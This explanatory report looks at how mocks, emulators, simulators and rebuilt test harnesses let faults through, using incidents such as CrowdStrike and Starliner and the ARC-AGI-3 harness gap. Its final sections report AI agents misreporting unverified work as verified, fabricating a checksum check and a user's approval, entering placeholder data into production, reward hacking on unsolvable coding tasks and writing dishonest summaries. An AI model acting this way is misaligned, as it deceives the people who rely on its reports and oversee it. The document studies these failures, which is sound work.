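| Different response | The mock returns "refunded" where the reference returns "pending" |
| Missing check on a call | The test never checks whether the service looked up the first request |
| Arguments not checked | The test checks that the service requested a refund, but not the amount |
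| Number of calls not checked | The test checks the latest refund request, but not whether there were others |
| Order not checked | The test accepts a refund request that comes before the lookup |
| Waiting not checked | The test checks that the service started a request, but not that it waited for the result |

DeepSeek by itself most often made errors in the responses, in 71% of the Java cases and 69% of the Python cases. The agents most often made errors in the checks on calls, in 67% of the Java cases and 82% of the Python cases. DeepSeek's Java percentages are all multiples of one seventh, so they may come from as few as seven cases.

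These experiments estimate r in the formula for a fault after a pass, but only for mistakes in how the code calls another component. None of the seeded faults changed how the other component behaves, so tests with a mock could catch all of them and still miss the provider's "pending" response.

### Failures between systems that work separately

Faults of that second kind show up in records of production failures. In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) studied cases in which two systems each followed their own specification but failed when they interacted. They read 55 public incident reports (20 from Google Cloud, 20 from Microsoft Azure and 15 from Amazon Web Services) and attributed 11 of the incidents (20%) to such failures. Those 11 lasted between ten minutes and 19 hours, and eight also disrupted other services.

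One of these incidents affected YouTube and Gmail. A monitor that was no longer registered reported that Google's User-ID system was using zero resources. A separate system that sets resource limits treated the zero as the expected load and lowered the User-ID system's limit. The User-ID system then had an outage.

Public incident reports seldom describe the code involved, so Tang and colleagues also searched the bug databases of seven open-source systems that companies often run together. They found 1,428 suitable reports that mentioned at least two of the systems, read a random sample of 360, and identified 120 failures of this type. They excluded problems found in testing, so all 120 had happened in use. About half (51%) arose when the systems exchanged data, and another 32% involved configuration or monitoring. Of the 120 failures, 74% involved a crash.

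A mock could easily hide many of these faults. For example, Spark, a system for analysing large amounts of data, stops if a file's size is negative. HDFS, a storage system that Spark reads from, gives compressed files a size of -1. A test of Spark would pass if it replaced HDFS with a mock that returned ordinary file sizes.

A failure similar to the double refund occurred with Flink, which processes streams of data and requests computing capacity from a system called YARN. Flink's code relied on YARN replying within half a second. When YARN took longer, Flink repeated every outstanding request and added a new one. The total passed 4,000 requests and overloaded YARN. A mock that replied immediately would not have triggered this failure.

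Tang and colleagues explain that each project's tests cover interactions among its own components, while a different team maintains the system it connects to. Testing the two together means installing and running both, which takes more work. Simulating an outage does not help much, because the other system is usually running and answering requests when these failures occur. A stub that injects errors can reproduce the problem only if its author already knows about the mismatch between the systems.

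A trial tool that tests Spark together with Hive, a system for storing and querying large tables, exposed 15 previously unreported discrepancies, and the developers have acknowledged nine. Both systems are mature and widely used, so this is fairly strong evidence that testing real components together finds faults that separate testing misses. It is weaker evidence about mocks in particular, because a project that never tested how the two systems interact would have missed the same faults as one that tested it with a mock.

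Other studies of incidents suggest that many failures come from outside the code that a unit test runs. *Does The Cloud Need Stabilizing?* (2018) cites a survey of 597 failure reports in which bugs in the code caused 15% of failures, configuration problems 10%, and bugs and misconfigurations introduced during upgrades and maintenance 16%. A test with mocks usually runs on one version of the code with settings chosen for the test, so it is unlikely to catch the last two kinds of failure.

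These percentages don't measure how often mocked tests miss faults. Incident reports describe only faults that got past every check, so they leave out the faults that mocked tests caught and the changes that passed mocked tests and then worked. If one in five serious outages comes from a mismatch between systems, it could be because mismatches are common or because ordinary tests are good at catching other kinds of faults.

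The published incidents are also a narrow selection. Tang and colleagues note that cloud companies typically report only their most severe failures. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) uses a company's internal records but also focuses on severe incidents. In a talk about the study, Satarin (2023) says the sample was 152 high-severity incidents at Microsoft Teams, all with complete postmortem reports.

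A larger collection of incident reports would not solve this problem. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) contains 950 reports from five cloud systems, with 911 root causes and 832 descriptions of how engineers limited the damage. To attribute one of these outages to a mock, an investigator would also need to know which tests ran before the release and what they ran against.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update for CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, a security program that runs on customers' computers, crashed Windows machines around the world, about 8.5 million of them by Microsoft's estimate. The outage is unusual because the company published an explanation of the cause, in *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (CrowdStrike, 2024).

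The sensor frequently receives new data files that specify which suspicious behaviour to look for. A part of the sensor called the Content Interpreter reads these files. Their rules compare values from the computer with values CrowdStrike's engineers have chosen. In February 2024, the company released a sensor with a new type of rule. The definition of this type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied the interpreter with only 20.

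The mismatch caused no trouble for months. In CrowdStrike's tests, the rules had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st position, so the interpreter did not need to read the 21st input. The first rules the company sent to customers also had a wildcard there, and they worked.

One of the rules in the July update required a specific value for the 21st input. Before release, a program called the Content Validator checked the update, assuming the sensor would supply 21 inputs, and approved it. On customers' machines, the sensor supplied only 20, so the interpreter read memory beyond the end of the list and Windows crashed.

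The validator was built on the same mistaken assumption as the rule's definition, much as the shop's fake provider was built on the agent's assumption about timeouts. The earlier tests missed the problem for a different reason. They ran the sensor's own code, but with data that never made it use the missing input, so a more realistic component would not have helped. The single tests on the Android emulator had a similar limitation, since they could not try out a delete tool without something to delete.

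To address both problems, CrowdStrike added a check on the number of inputs when engineers build the sensor and another when the interpreter reads them. It also extended its tests to rules without wildcards, and it now releases updates in stages, starting with a limited group of machines. The faulty rule from July 2024 would have crashed the first test computer that ran it with the sensor then in use.

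## What rebuilt test harnesses, emulators and simulators miss

CrowdStrike's early tests missed the fault because of the data they used. A test harness determines the test data and much else, including the code's settings, its time limit and which result counts as a pass. An agent that writes its own harness makes all of these choices again, perhaps without noticing, so its results can differ from the original harness's even if it tests the real code.

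### What a harness determines

Suppose the shop's test harness needs a database that the agent cannot reach. The agent writes a short script that calls the same refund code, and it reports that the refund tests pass. The script might differ from the shop's harness in several ways:

| | Shop's harness | Agent's script | Fault the script could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data | 500 past orders, some partly refunded | One new order | The service refunds the full price of an order it has already partly refunded |
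| Settings | Those of the deployed service | The defaults | The deployed service has an outdated access key |
| Time limit | Ten seconds per refund | None | A lookup takes a minute |
| Attempts | One | Up to three, and one pass is enough | The refund fails half the time |
| Condition for a pass | The records show one refund of the right amount | The code finishes without an exception | The customer gets the money twice |

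The number of attempts affects how often a test reports a failure. If a refund fails at random half the time, the shop's harness reports a failure in half its runs. The script reports a failure only when all three attempts fail, which happens in one run out of eight.

Anyone building a harness to evaluate language models must also choose the wording of the prompt, the format of the answer, the tools available, how much of the session the model can still see, and how many steps it may take. Several organisations have run the same model on the same tasks with different harnesses, so we can see how much these choices change a score.

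### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar problems. The games come without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and goal by playing. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many moves it needs compared with people.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on ARC Prize's standard harness.

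The main difference is what the model keeps between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis of the previous version, describes both setups. On the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Other models show similar gaps:

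| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. On the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per entry, has Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100%.

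ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to find out how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. A result from one doesn't carry over to the other. Developers learn more from the score whose harness is closer to the software they will deploy. If that software discards the model's reasoning after each request, a score of 100% with the reasoning preserved is weak evidence of how the model will perform there.

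Changing the harness can also change how much other settings appear to matter. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. A developer who tested only on the standard harness would conclude that the effort level matters a great deal, even though it hardly affects scores with the adapter.

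Comparisons over time have the same problem. ARC Prize's list gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, a rise of 92 points, but the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, which produced GPT-5.6's score, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%. So the new model accounts for about 55 of the 92 points, and the other 37 appeared only when the harness also changed.

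The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in giving the harness all the credit. OpenAI had already tried the same two features on the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With them, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness. But its overall score had been so low that tripling it still left it far below 99%.

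With a more elaborate harness, the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 95.35% on the public set of ARC-AGI-3 games, where it had previously scored 13.33%. The harness, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan their moves. Part of the gain may come from extra attempts. If Sol scored below 80 on a game, the harness reran it at a higher effort level and kept the better score.

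OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about how to interpret such results. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, while ARC Prize defended a standard setup as the fair way to compare companies. Both positions imply that a score depends on both the model and the harness. An agent that rebuilds a benchmark's harness and reports a score above the published one may therefore have improved the system it was working on, or may only have changed the test.

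### An internal version that hid a bug

Differences like these can arise even when a company tests its own product. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that the agent had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes and says that neither staff use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems at first.

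Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. One change was supposed to clear the old reasoning once if a user left a session idle for more than an hour, which would make the session cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, the program cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. The model was left with less and less record of what it was trying to do, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

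The faulty code got past human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a quick test would not trigger it. An experiment with message queues on Anthropic's internal servers also made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to the way Claude Code displays the model's thinking hid the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested external builds. Finding the cause took them more than a week.

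Another change was an instruction to the model to keep its messages short. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks, and the evaluations it chose showed no loss of quality. After the complaints, engineers ran a wider set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. The earlier results were accurate for the tasks they covered.

Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public build. This takes little effort and removes one difference between what testers and users run, which was the internal experiment. It would not by itself have exposed the reasoning bug, because the display change hid that bug in public builds too. The company also plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable.

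### A spacecraft test that ended too soon

In December 2019, Boeing launched its Starliner capsule on a first test flight to the International Space Station, with nobody on board, but the capsule never reached the station. NASA and Boeing jointly reviewed two software errors and a communications problem, and NASA published the findings. The software errors are examples of what large, careful tests can miss.

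Starliner was supposed to set its clock from the rocket during the final countdown, when the rocket has the correct time. It read the rocket's clock too early, so its own clock was 11 hours off. After separating from the rocket, the capsule was due to fire its engines at a time set by its own clock in order to reach orbit. It missed the manoeuvre, and mission managers had to cancel the docking and shorten the flight to two days.

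Boeing had tested the software with United Launch Alliance, the rocket's maker. At a briefing covered by SpaceNews, Boeing's Starliner manager, John Mulholland, said the company had divided the mission into phases and tested each one separately. The launch test ended when the capsule separated. The clock would already have been wrong by then, but the first manoeuvre that depended on it came later. Mulholland said a test that continued through that manoeuvre would have revealed the error.

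Boeing's engineers thought it more logical to do much of the testing in smaller pieces, because a run from launch to docking takes more than a day. But each piece has to start from a state that somebody supplies. A separate test of the orbital phase, for instance, needs a clock setting, and if the test's author enters the correct time, the engines fire on schedule in the test.

The other software error involved an emulator. Before re-entry, Starliner drops its service module, which carries the main thrusters. The software that controls these thrusters needs a map showing which valve belongs to which thruster, and it needs a different map after the module separates. The documents describing the propulsion controller, which operates the valves, included only the map for before separation.

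When Boeing tested this software, another team was using the real controller for a test firing of the service module, so the engineers used an emulator instead. Testing with the emulator did not reveal that the second map was missing. With the wrong map, the service module could have struck the crew capsule after separation and put the landing at risk.

The clock error led Boeing and NASA to review the software for the rest of the flight, which they might otherwise have had no reason to do. They found the valve error and sent a correction to the spacecraft about three hours before landing.

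An emulator can be good enough for its purpose. The Android emulator, for example, exposed faults in DroidTool's database tools. Starliner's emulator was inadequate for testing the very part of the software that was wrong. The review team called for 61 corrective actions, including more complete end-to-end tests and emulators "similar enough to the actual flight system to adequately uncover issues". That standard is sensible but hard to apply in advance, because the engineers who overlooked the second map had no reason to check whether the emulator would reveal that it was missing.

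Mulholland offered a remedy that is easier to follow. He said that Boeing would specify the exact hardware that has to be in the laboratory for each test, so people can at least see when a controller is missing. The review team had also recommended a mission rehearsal as an extra integration test. Boeing adopted the idea and, according to SciTechDaily, will hold a rehearsal before every future flight.

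### Robot programs and their judges

Coding agents now write programs for robots too, and most of the testing happens in simulators. Running a program on a real robot takes up the robot's time, and someone has to put the objects back before the next attempt. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, describes a typical session in which an agent writes a program to put a coffee pot on a stove. The simulated gripper closes beside the handle, so the agent corrects the gripper's aim and runs the program again from 50 starting positions.

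Such practice can bring large improvements. ASPIRE, one of the systems they cover, raised its average success on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated handling tasks, from 14% to 62% by combining detailed feedback from each run with a library of earlier repairs. Roboticists call the difference between a program's behaviour in simulation and on the robot the *sim-to-real gap*, and Li and colleagues observe that researchers rarely measure whether an individual pass in simulation also holds on the robot. A figure such as 62% therefore shows how well the agent learned to pass in the simulator, but not how much worse it would do on a real robot.

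Besides the simulator, the stand-in needs a way to decide whether the program succeeded. In a simulator, a short piece of code can read the pot's exact position. A robot has only its cameras and other sensors, so researchers often use a second AI model to judge success from images. On the FailBench benchmark, the best of 13 such judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the judge identifies correctly. Random guessing would score 0.5.

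The formula for a fault after a pass assumed that a correct change always passes. To allow for a judge that sometimes rejects good work, let *a* be the share of correct attempts that it rejects:

P(fault | pass) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

Suppose that 30% of attempts fail and that the judge correctly classifies 77% of both successes and failures, so p = 0.3, r = 0.77 and a = 0.23. An attempt that the judge passes then has about an 11% chance of having failed, which is a useful improvement on 30%.

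The judge becomes much less useful if the agent keeps revising its program until it gets a pass. Suppose the agent tries five versions and all of them fail. The judge detects each failure with a probability of 0.77, so if its mistakes are independent, it rejects all five about 27% of the time (0.77⁵) and accepts at least one about 73% of the time. The mistakes may well not be independent, since a judge could misread every image taken from the same angle. It would then either reject all five versions or accept the first one.

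Code that checks for success by reading the simulator's state can also be wrong. In a study of failed attempts on the OpenRUA system, about a quarter involved a success condition that was missing from the instructions or contradicted them. These mistakes make good programs look bad, though the usual worry is that bad programs will pass. They also give an agent that can see the condition a reason to satisfy it instead of following the instructions.

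### Success signals about the wrong object

A program may accurately report success at something other than what the user cares about. Kim (2026) came across this problem repeatedly while preparing the experiment in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*. The experiment gave 16 agents a database of 12,499 metal-organic frameworks, which are crystals full of tiny pores, and up to a week to find the one that would store the most methane. The agents could not make the crystals, so they ran simulations of gas entering and leaving them.

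Before the experiment, Kim tested the equipment with two other agents for 65.5 hours. The trial exposed more than a dozen cases in which a success signal referred to the wrong object. In one, a simulation stopped on a fatal input error but still returned the exit code for success. Kim's program for restarting stalled agents had never been tested on a running process, and the module for submitting jobs had never run. The program that set up each agent's files would have supplied the wrong database while reporting that it had verified the files.

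All of these signals were genuine. The simulation program did exit normally, for example, but that showed only that the process had ended, and the user wanted to know whether it had calculated anything. An agent that builds a harness in a hurry can easily make the same mistake. A script that prints "passed" whenever the test command exits normally may do so even when the command has found no tests to run.

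After the trial, Kim adopted a rule that success must be judged from the file or result the work was supposed to produce. A simulation counted as complete only if the expected output files existed. Likewise, the monitoring program checked whether an agent's transcript was getting longer, because a separate status file could suggest that the agent was active when it was blocked or dead. Before the experiment could start, a new simulation on the finished setup had to reproduce a known value.

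The rule is good and easy for an agent to follow, but it can only establish that the work produced a proper result. In the main experiment, 15 of the 16 agents named the same copper-based crystal as the best in the database and calculated almost identical capacities for it. Eight agents had to repeat their main calculation from saved files before reporting it. All eight succeeded, and seven of them were among the 15 that chose this crystal.

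The database entry for the crystal was itself a stand-in for the real material, and it was incomplete. The material has charged groups of boron and chlorine atoms between its layers, and whoever prepared the entry had removed them along with the solvent. The simulator treated the empty space as room for methane, so the entry appeared to hold more methane than any correct entry. The calculation was correct for the structure in the file, and repeating it gave the same answer because the file had not changed.

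At least ten agents noticed oddities in the crystal, such as exposed copper atoms and an unusually large amount of empty space, but took them as reasons for its excellent performance. One agent added up the electric charges and found a positive surplus of eight, from which it should have concluded that part of the structure was missing. Instead, it balanced the surplus with negative groups that it expected in such a material but that were not in the file.

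A simple check for database entries whose charges did not balance would have caught the error. Kim had run this check before the experiment, but the agents did not receive the list of 406 entries it flagged. Six of those entries, including the copper crystal, also had enough false empty space to distort the results.

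## Whether AI agents tend to check against stand-ins of their own making

The agents in Kim's experiment worked from a database that somebody else had prepared. Coding agents often build the stand-in themselves, as the shop's agent did with its fake provider. Whether this is a habit depends on how often agents use stand-ins, whether they do so when they could have used the real system, and whether they tell the user. Researchers have good data only on how often agents use stand-ins, and that data covers only the test doubles that agents leave in a project's code.

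### How often agents add test doubles

The largest count comes from Hora and Robbes, who searched the histories of public software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each history is a series of *commits*, which are saved sets of edits with a named author. From 114,098 active projects, they kept the 2,168 that were mainly in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript and contained a settings file for Claude Code, GitHub Copilot or Cursor. Those projects had about 1.25 million commits from 2025.

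Hora and Robbes counted a commit as an agent's if it listed an agent as author or co-author. They inspected 500 of these by hand and found no errors. To find test doubles, they searched the test files for names containing words such as "mock", "stub", "fake", "spy" or "dummy", and counted a commit as adding a double if it introduced at least one new such name. They checked 100 of these commits by hand, and 94 were correct.

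Agents changed test files in 23% of their 48,563 commits, compared with 13% for other contributors. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' added test doubles, compared with 26% of the others'. The paper's abstract mistakenly presents the 36% as a share of all the agents' commits. As a share of all commits, the figures are about 8% for agents and about 3% for other contributors.

The ten-point gap shrinks in narrower comparisons. The second row here follows from the study's raw counts, and the last two compare agents with other contributors to the same repositories:

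| Commits that changed tests | Agents' commits that added doubles | Other commits that added doubles |
|---|---|---|
| All repositories | 36% | 26% |
| Repositories created in 2025 | 34% | 29% |
| Repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits (median) | 27% | 24% |
| Repositories with 50 or more agent commits (median) | 36% | 28% |

In the repositories with fewer agent commits, the effect size was practically zero, but the data were limited. Agents had typically changed tests in only five commits per repository, so one commit could move a repository's percentage by 20 points. In the repositories with more agent commits, the effect was small. A randomly chosen agent percentage from that group would be higher than a randomly chosen non-agent percentage about 63% of the time, ignoring ties.

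Hora and Robbes also report that agents use a narrower range of test doubles than other contributors do. In the 496 repositories where agents had added any, they had used a name containing "mock" in 95%, "spy" in 33% and "fake" in 32%. For other contributors, the figures were 91%, 51% and 57%.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. The percentages count repositories where a name appeared at least once, and other contributors usually made many more commits in which it could appear. In the less active group, the typical repository had one commit from agents that added doubles and 12 from other contributors. If both groups included a fake in one in ten such commits, the chance of finding at least one fake would be 10% for the agents and 72% for the others. The names also don't reliably show which kind of double was used. For example, a programmer can use MagicMock, a class in Python's standard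 testing library, as a stub, a spy or a true mock.

### What else could explain the difference

Agents and people may do different work. In *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests from five coding agents. A *pull request* is a proposed change, often made up of several commits, that maintainers can review before accepting. For OpenAI's Codex, 55% of pull requests that added a feature included tests, compared with 36% for bug fixes and 8% for documentation. The mix of tasks affects how often tests appear, and it may affect how often doubles appear too. Haque and colleagues did not separate tests by type or compare agents with people.

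In *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) read a sample of pull requests that contained tests. Those made with agents added new tests alongside new code in 68% of cases, compared with 55% for people working alone. People working alone more often modified existing tests.

This matters because Hora and Robbes counted only new names. Someone writing a new test file has to introduce its doubles, while someone editing an old one can reuse those already there. Suppose everyone adds doubles in half of their changes with new tests and in a tenth of the rest. A group that adds new tests in 68% of its changes would add doubles in 37%, and a group that adds new tests in 55% would add doubles in 32%. That would produce half of the ten-point gap, although both groups treat the same job identically.

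Searching by name may distort the count as well. The manual check showed that most of the commits the search found did add doubles, but it didn't measure how many doubles the search missed. The search would find a class called FakeProvider in the shop's tests but miss the same class if it were called InMemoryProvider. If agents choose more explicit names than people do, some of the gap comes from naming.

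Errors in the author labels could instead mean that the true gap is larger than ten points. A person may have written the doubles in a commit that lists an agent as co-author, but a person may also commit an agent's work under their own name. All 2,168 repositories had settings files for agents, yet 949 had no commit with an agent's name on it. Any unlabelled agent work in the comparison group would make the two groups look more alike.

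Differences between projects are much bigger than the gap. In the ten repositories where agents made the most commits adding doubles, the share of agents' test commits that added them ranged from 14% in liam, a tool for drawing database diagrams, to 70% in Home Assistant, a home-automation project. Home Assistant instructs agents to mock outside services. Browser Use has the opposite rule, "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects", with an exception for language models. Agents had added doubles there in only five commits, three of which involved language models. Most projects leave the choice to the agent. A search in October 2025 found about 112,000 of the instruction files that Claude Code reads, and only 13,000 of them mentioned mocks.

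An earlier experiment that Hora and Robbes cite avoids the problem of different tasks by comparing the mocking decisions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with those of developers on the same code, from Apache Dubbo. The model tended to create more mocks than the developers did. This supports the view that models use doubles more readily than people do, but the experiment covered only one system and a model that is now old.

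### Studies that find agents' tests similar to people's

Two other studies from 2026 found little difference in quality between tests written by agents and tests written by people. Milanese and colleagues compared 6,582 pull requests made with agents to 3,122 made by people alone. About 43% of the pull requests made with agents included tests, compared with 40% of those made by people alone. In the pull requests that included tests, tests made up 40% of the changed lines when agents were involved and 23% when they weren't.

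They also counted ten *test smells*, signs of poor design such as pausing for a fixed time. All the differences were negligible. The paper gives identical figures for two unrelated smells in the agents' group, so one of those rows is probably a copying mistake. None of the ten smells concerns doubles, so a test suite could replace every outside component with a badly written mock and still score well.

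In *Testing with AI Agents*, Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) measured *coverage*, the share of a program's code that its tests execute. They chose ten TypeScript projects in which agents had added many tests, but could measure coverage in only three. Agents' tests raised it about as much as people's did, or slightly more. The comparison includes 59 commits by agents, and the average changes in coverage were all below a quarter of a percentage point. One of the three was liam, where agents seldom add test doubles.

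Coverage would not reveal the problem anyway, because the shop's 24 tests execute the same lines of the refund service whether a fake or the real provider responds. Both studies are therefore compatible with the finding that agents add more test doubles, though they make it less likely that agents' tests are generally careless.

Agents probably add test doubles somewhat more often than people do, by three to ten percentage points depending on the comparison. But a commit contains only what the agent or the user chose to keep. If an agent pastes a function into a scratch file, tests the copy and deletes the file, the project's history has no record of it. The same is true of a temporary test harness. Counting commits misses these stand-ins, which are the ones an agent is most likely to have used when it reports "verified" without explaining how.

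### Why an agent might not use the real system

An agent that cannot reach a payment provider has little alternative to faking it. But Hora and Robbes quote Kent Beck, a programmer known for his work on testing, who complains that a model sometimes uses a mock when the real object would have been fine. None of these studies recorded whether the real component was available each time an agent used a stand-in, so they don't establish how common this is. There are several possible reasons for the behaviour, but the evidence for each is indirect.

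The most innocent explanation is lack of access. Agents often work in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, and they may have no password or key for the outside service. Spadini and others found that people mostly use mocks for similar reasons. The agents in MockBench had no access to the real components.

Lack of access doesn't explain every case. Some of the best evidence is in *system cards*, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic's (2026) card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a session in which an employee asked Claude to rebuild a program that produces revenue reports. Claude ran several checks that did not execute the program, and simulated its list of permitted actions. It was also supposed to run the program and had a procedure for doing so, but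 it skipped this step. Claude reported that the work was "verified end-to-end", but the employee immediately ran the program and it failed.

An agent may also use a stand-in to save time and resources. Boeing tested Starliner in pieces partly to avoid very long runs, and an agent with a slow system to test might sensibly do the same. But the revenue program was quick to run, and Anthropic labels that case "skipped cheap verification". An agent may also misjudge its remaining resources. In another session, the model was supposed to search a collection of papers thoroughly but stopped after one search. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words suggested that the model associated stopping with running out of tokens (the units of text it can process), although it had 2.43 million left. Anthropic warns that this tool sometimes produces false descriptions.

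Training may also favour stand-ins. Developers train coding agents partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program or another model grades the agent's attempts at many tasks, and training makes highly graded behaviour more likely. If the grader rewards passing tests without checking whether they ran against a real provider or a fake one, the agent gets the same grade for using the fake, which takes less work.

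There is evidence that training has effects of this general kind. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts and found cases where the model chose its answer by guessing what a hidden test would catch, and others where it made up missing inputs. Anthropic also found signs that the model was aware of a grader in some coding tasks, usually without mentioning it. Most of this awareness seemed passive, and when it did influence behaviour, it mainly affected superficial communication habits. The analysis used another version of the model and relied largely on the same translation tool, though a second method supported its results.

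The clearest sign that models sometimes put passing the tests ahead of solving the problem comes from coding problems that have no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, cheated on 37.5% of these problems, and on 20% when told not to cheat. Nobody in these studies changed the training reward and then counted how often models used stand-ins, so the link between training and mocks remains a reasonable guess.

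Agents may use doubles simply because people do. Models learn from huge amounts of public code, and in Hora and Robbes's data more than a quarter of ordinary test commits add doubles. Agents also read a project's existing tests before writing new ones. In the repositories with the most agent activity, however, the agents' rates were 36% in Python and 35% in JavaScript and TypeScript, compared with median rates of 30% and 22% for other contributors. Agents therefore seem to bring some of the habit with them rather than copying it all from the project, although differences in tasks might produce the same pattern.

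Finally, an agent may overlook an instruction or forget that a better option exists. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude, while improving a website, built its own tool to take screenshots of the pages. The tool risked taking over the user's browser during a video meeting. Claude's saved notes already recorded that the user preferred an established tool called Playwright, along with a method known to work on that computer. When Claude eventually read the notes, it captured all 34 screens in a single run. The session shows how an agent can build a replacement for something already available, although the replacement here was a screenshot tool and not a stand-in for the website.

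These reasons need different remedies. A test account with the payment provider would help the shop's agent if it lacks access, but it wouldn't help an agent that has a working account and forgets about it.

### Made-up data in place of real data

Sometimes an agent needs a file or a result that doesn't exist and invents one. Any check that uses this stand-in gives no evidence about the real data.

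Anthropic tested for this tendency with two sets of 500 prompts. One set asked the model to perform tasks such as running code or reading a file without giving it the tools to do so. Claude Mythos 5 responded honestly to 87% of these prompts and Claude Opus 4.8 to 95%. The other set referred to something missing, such as an attachment. Mythos 5 avoided inventing the missing item in 82% of cases, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 94% for Mythos Preview, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better at this. The failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, at least for the first set, because Anthropic originally built it from prompts that an earlier model had failed.

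Such inventions were much rarer in actual use inside the company, where monitoring found fabrications that might affect security in less than 0.01% of the model's responses. In one, Claude could not find the published checksum (a code that shows whether a download is intact) for a piece of software, so it made up the verification. In another, it invented a message in which the user approved a change to an experiment, and then made the change. A long session can contain hundreds of responses, so the share of sessions affected would be higher.

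Agents can also put invented data into the deployed system. *Reward Hacking* reports that one of the faults Anthropic saw was placeholder data entered into what appeared to be production systems. At the shop, an agent might find a refund without an order number and enter a plausible one.

Research done by agents is particularly exposed to this problem because readers often see only the finished write-up. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems that automate parts of scientific work, mostly in computing. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Without those, an outsider who reads the code has no direct way to confirm that a reported number came from running it.

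### Whether agents disclose what they did

A stand-in does much less harm if the agent mentions it. The figure closest to this question comes from a review by Anthropic of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Claude Mythos 5 by Anthropic staff. Another Claude model searched the transcripts for clear mistakes and sorted them into groups. In 16 cases (1.8%), including the revenue report, Claude had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In another 41, it had stated guesses as facts.

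With a sample of this size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 3% because of random variation alone. There is more uncertainty about what the figure covers. Many of the 886 uses probably involved no claim of verification, so the share of such claims that are false must be higher than 1.8%. The searching model may also have missed cases, particularly when the user never discovered the problem. The 16 cases include any kind of unfinished or unverified work, so the number that involved stand-ins is unknown.

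The same document includes a case the search might have missed, because Anthropic presents it as a typical and largely successful session. Claude had run a script that translated safety-test prompts into six languages. It then changed the code and described the result as "verified by tonight's run", although that run had used the earlier version. The user had to push Claude to run the final code.

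Anthropic also has a controlled test of honesty in summaries. Its researchers chose transcripts from earlier training runs that contained obvious failures, such as failing tests or features the agent never built, and in which the original model had misled the user at the end. They gave each transcript to a new model as if it were that model's own work and asked for a summary. Some requests included praise for doing a great job. A summary counted as dishonest if it didn't mention the failures.

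Recent Claude models give dishonest summaries far less often than earlier ones. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that analysed the system card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic similarly reports that earlier models misled the user in more than half of cases, and that Mythos 5 is slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but far better than the other Claude models tested.

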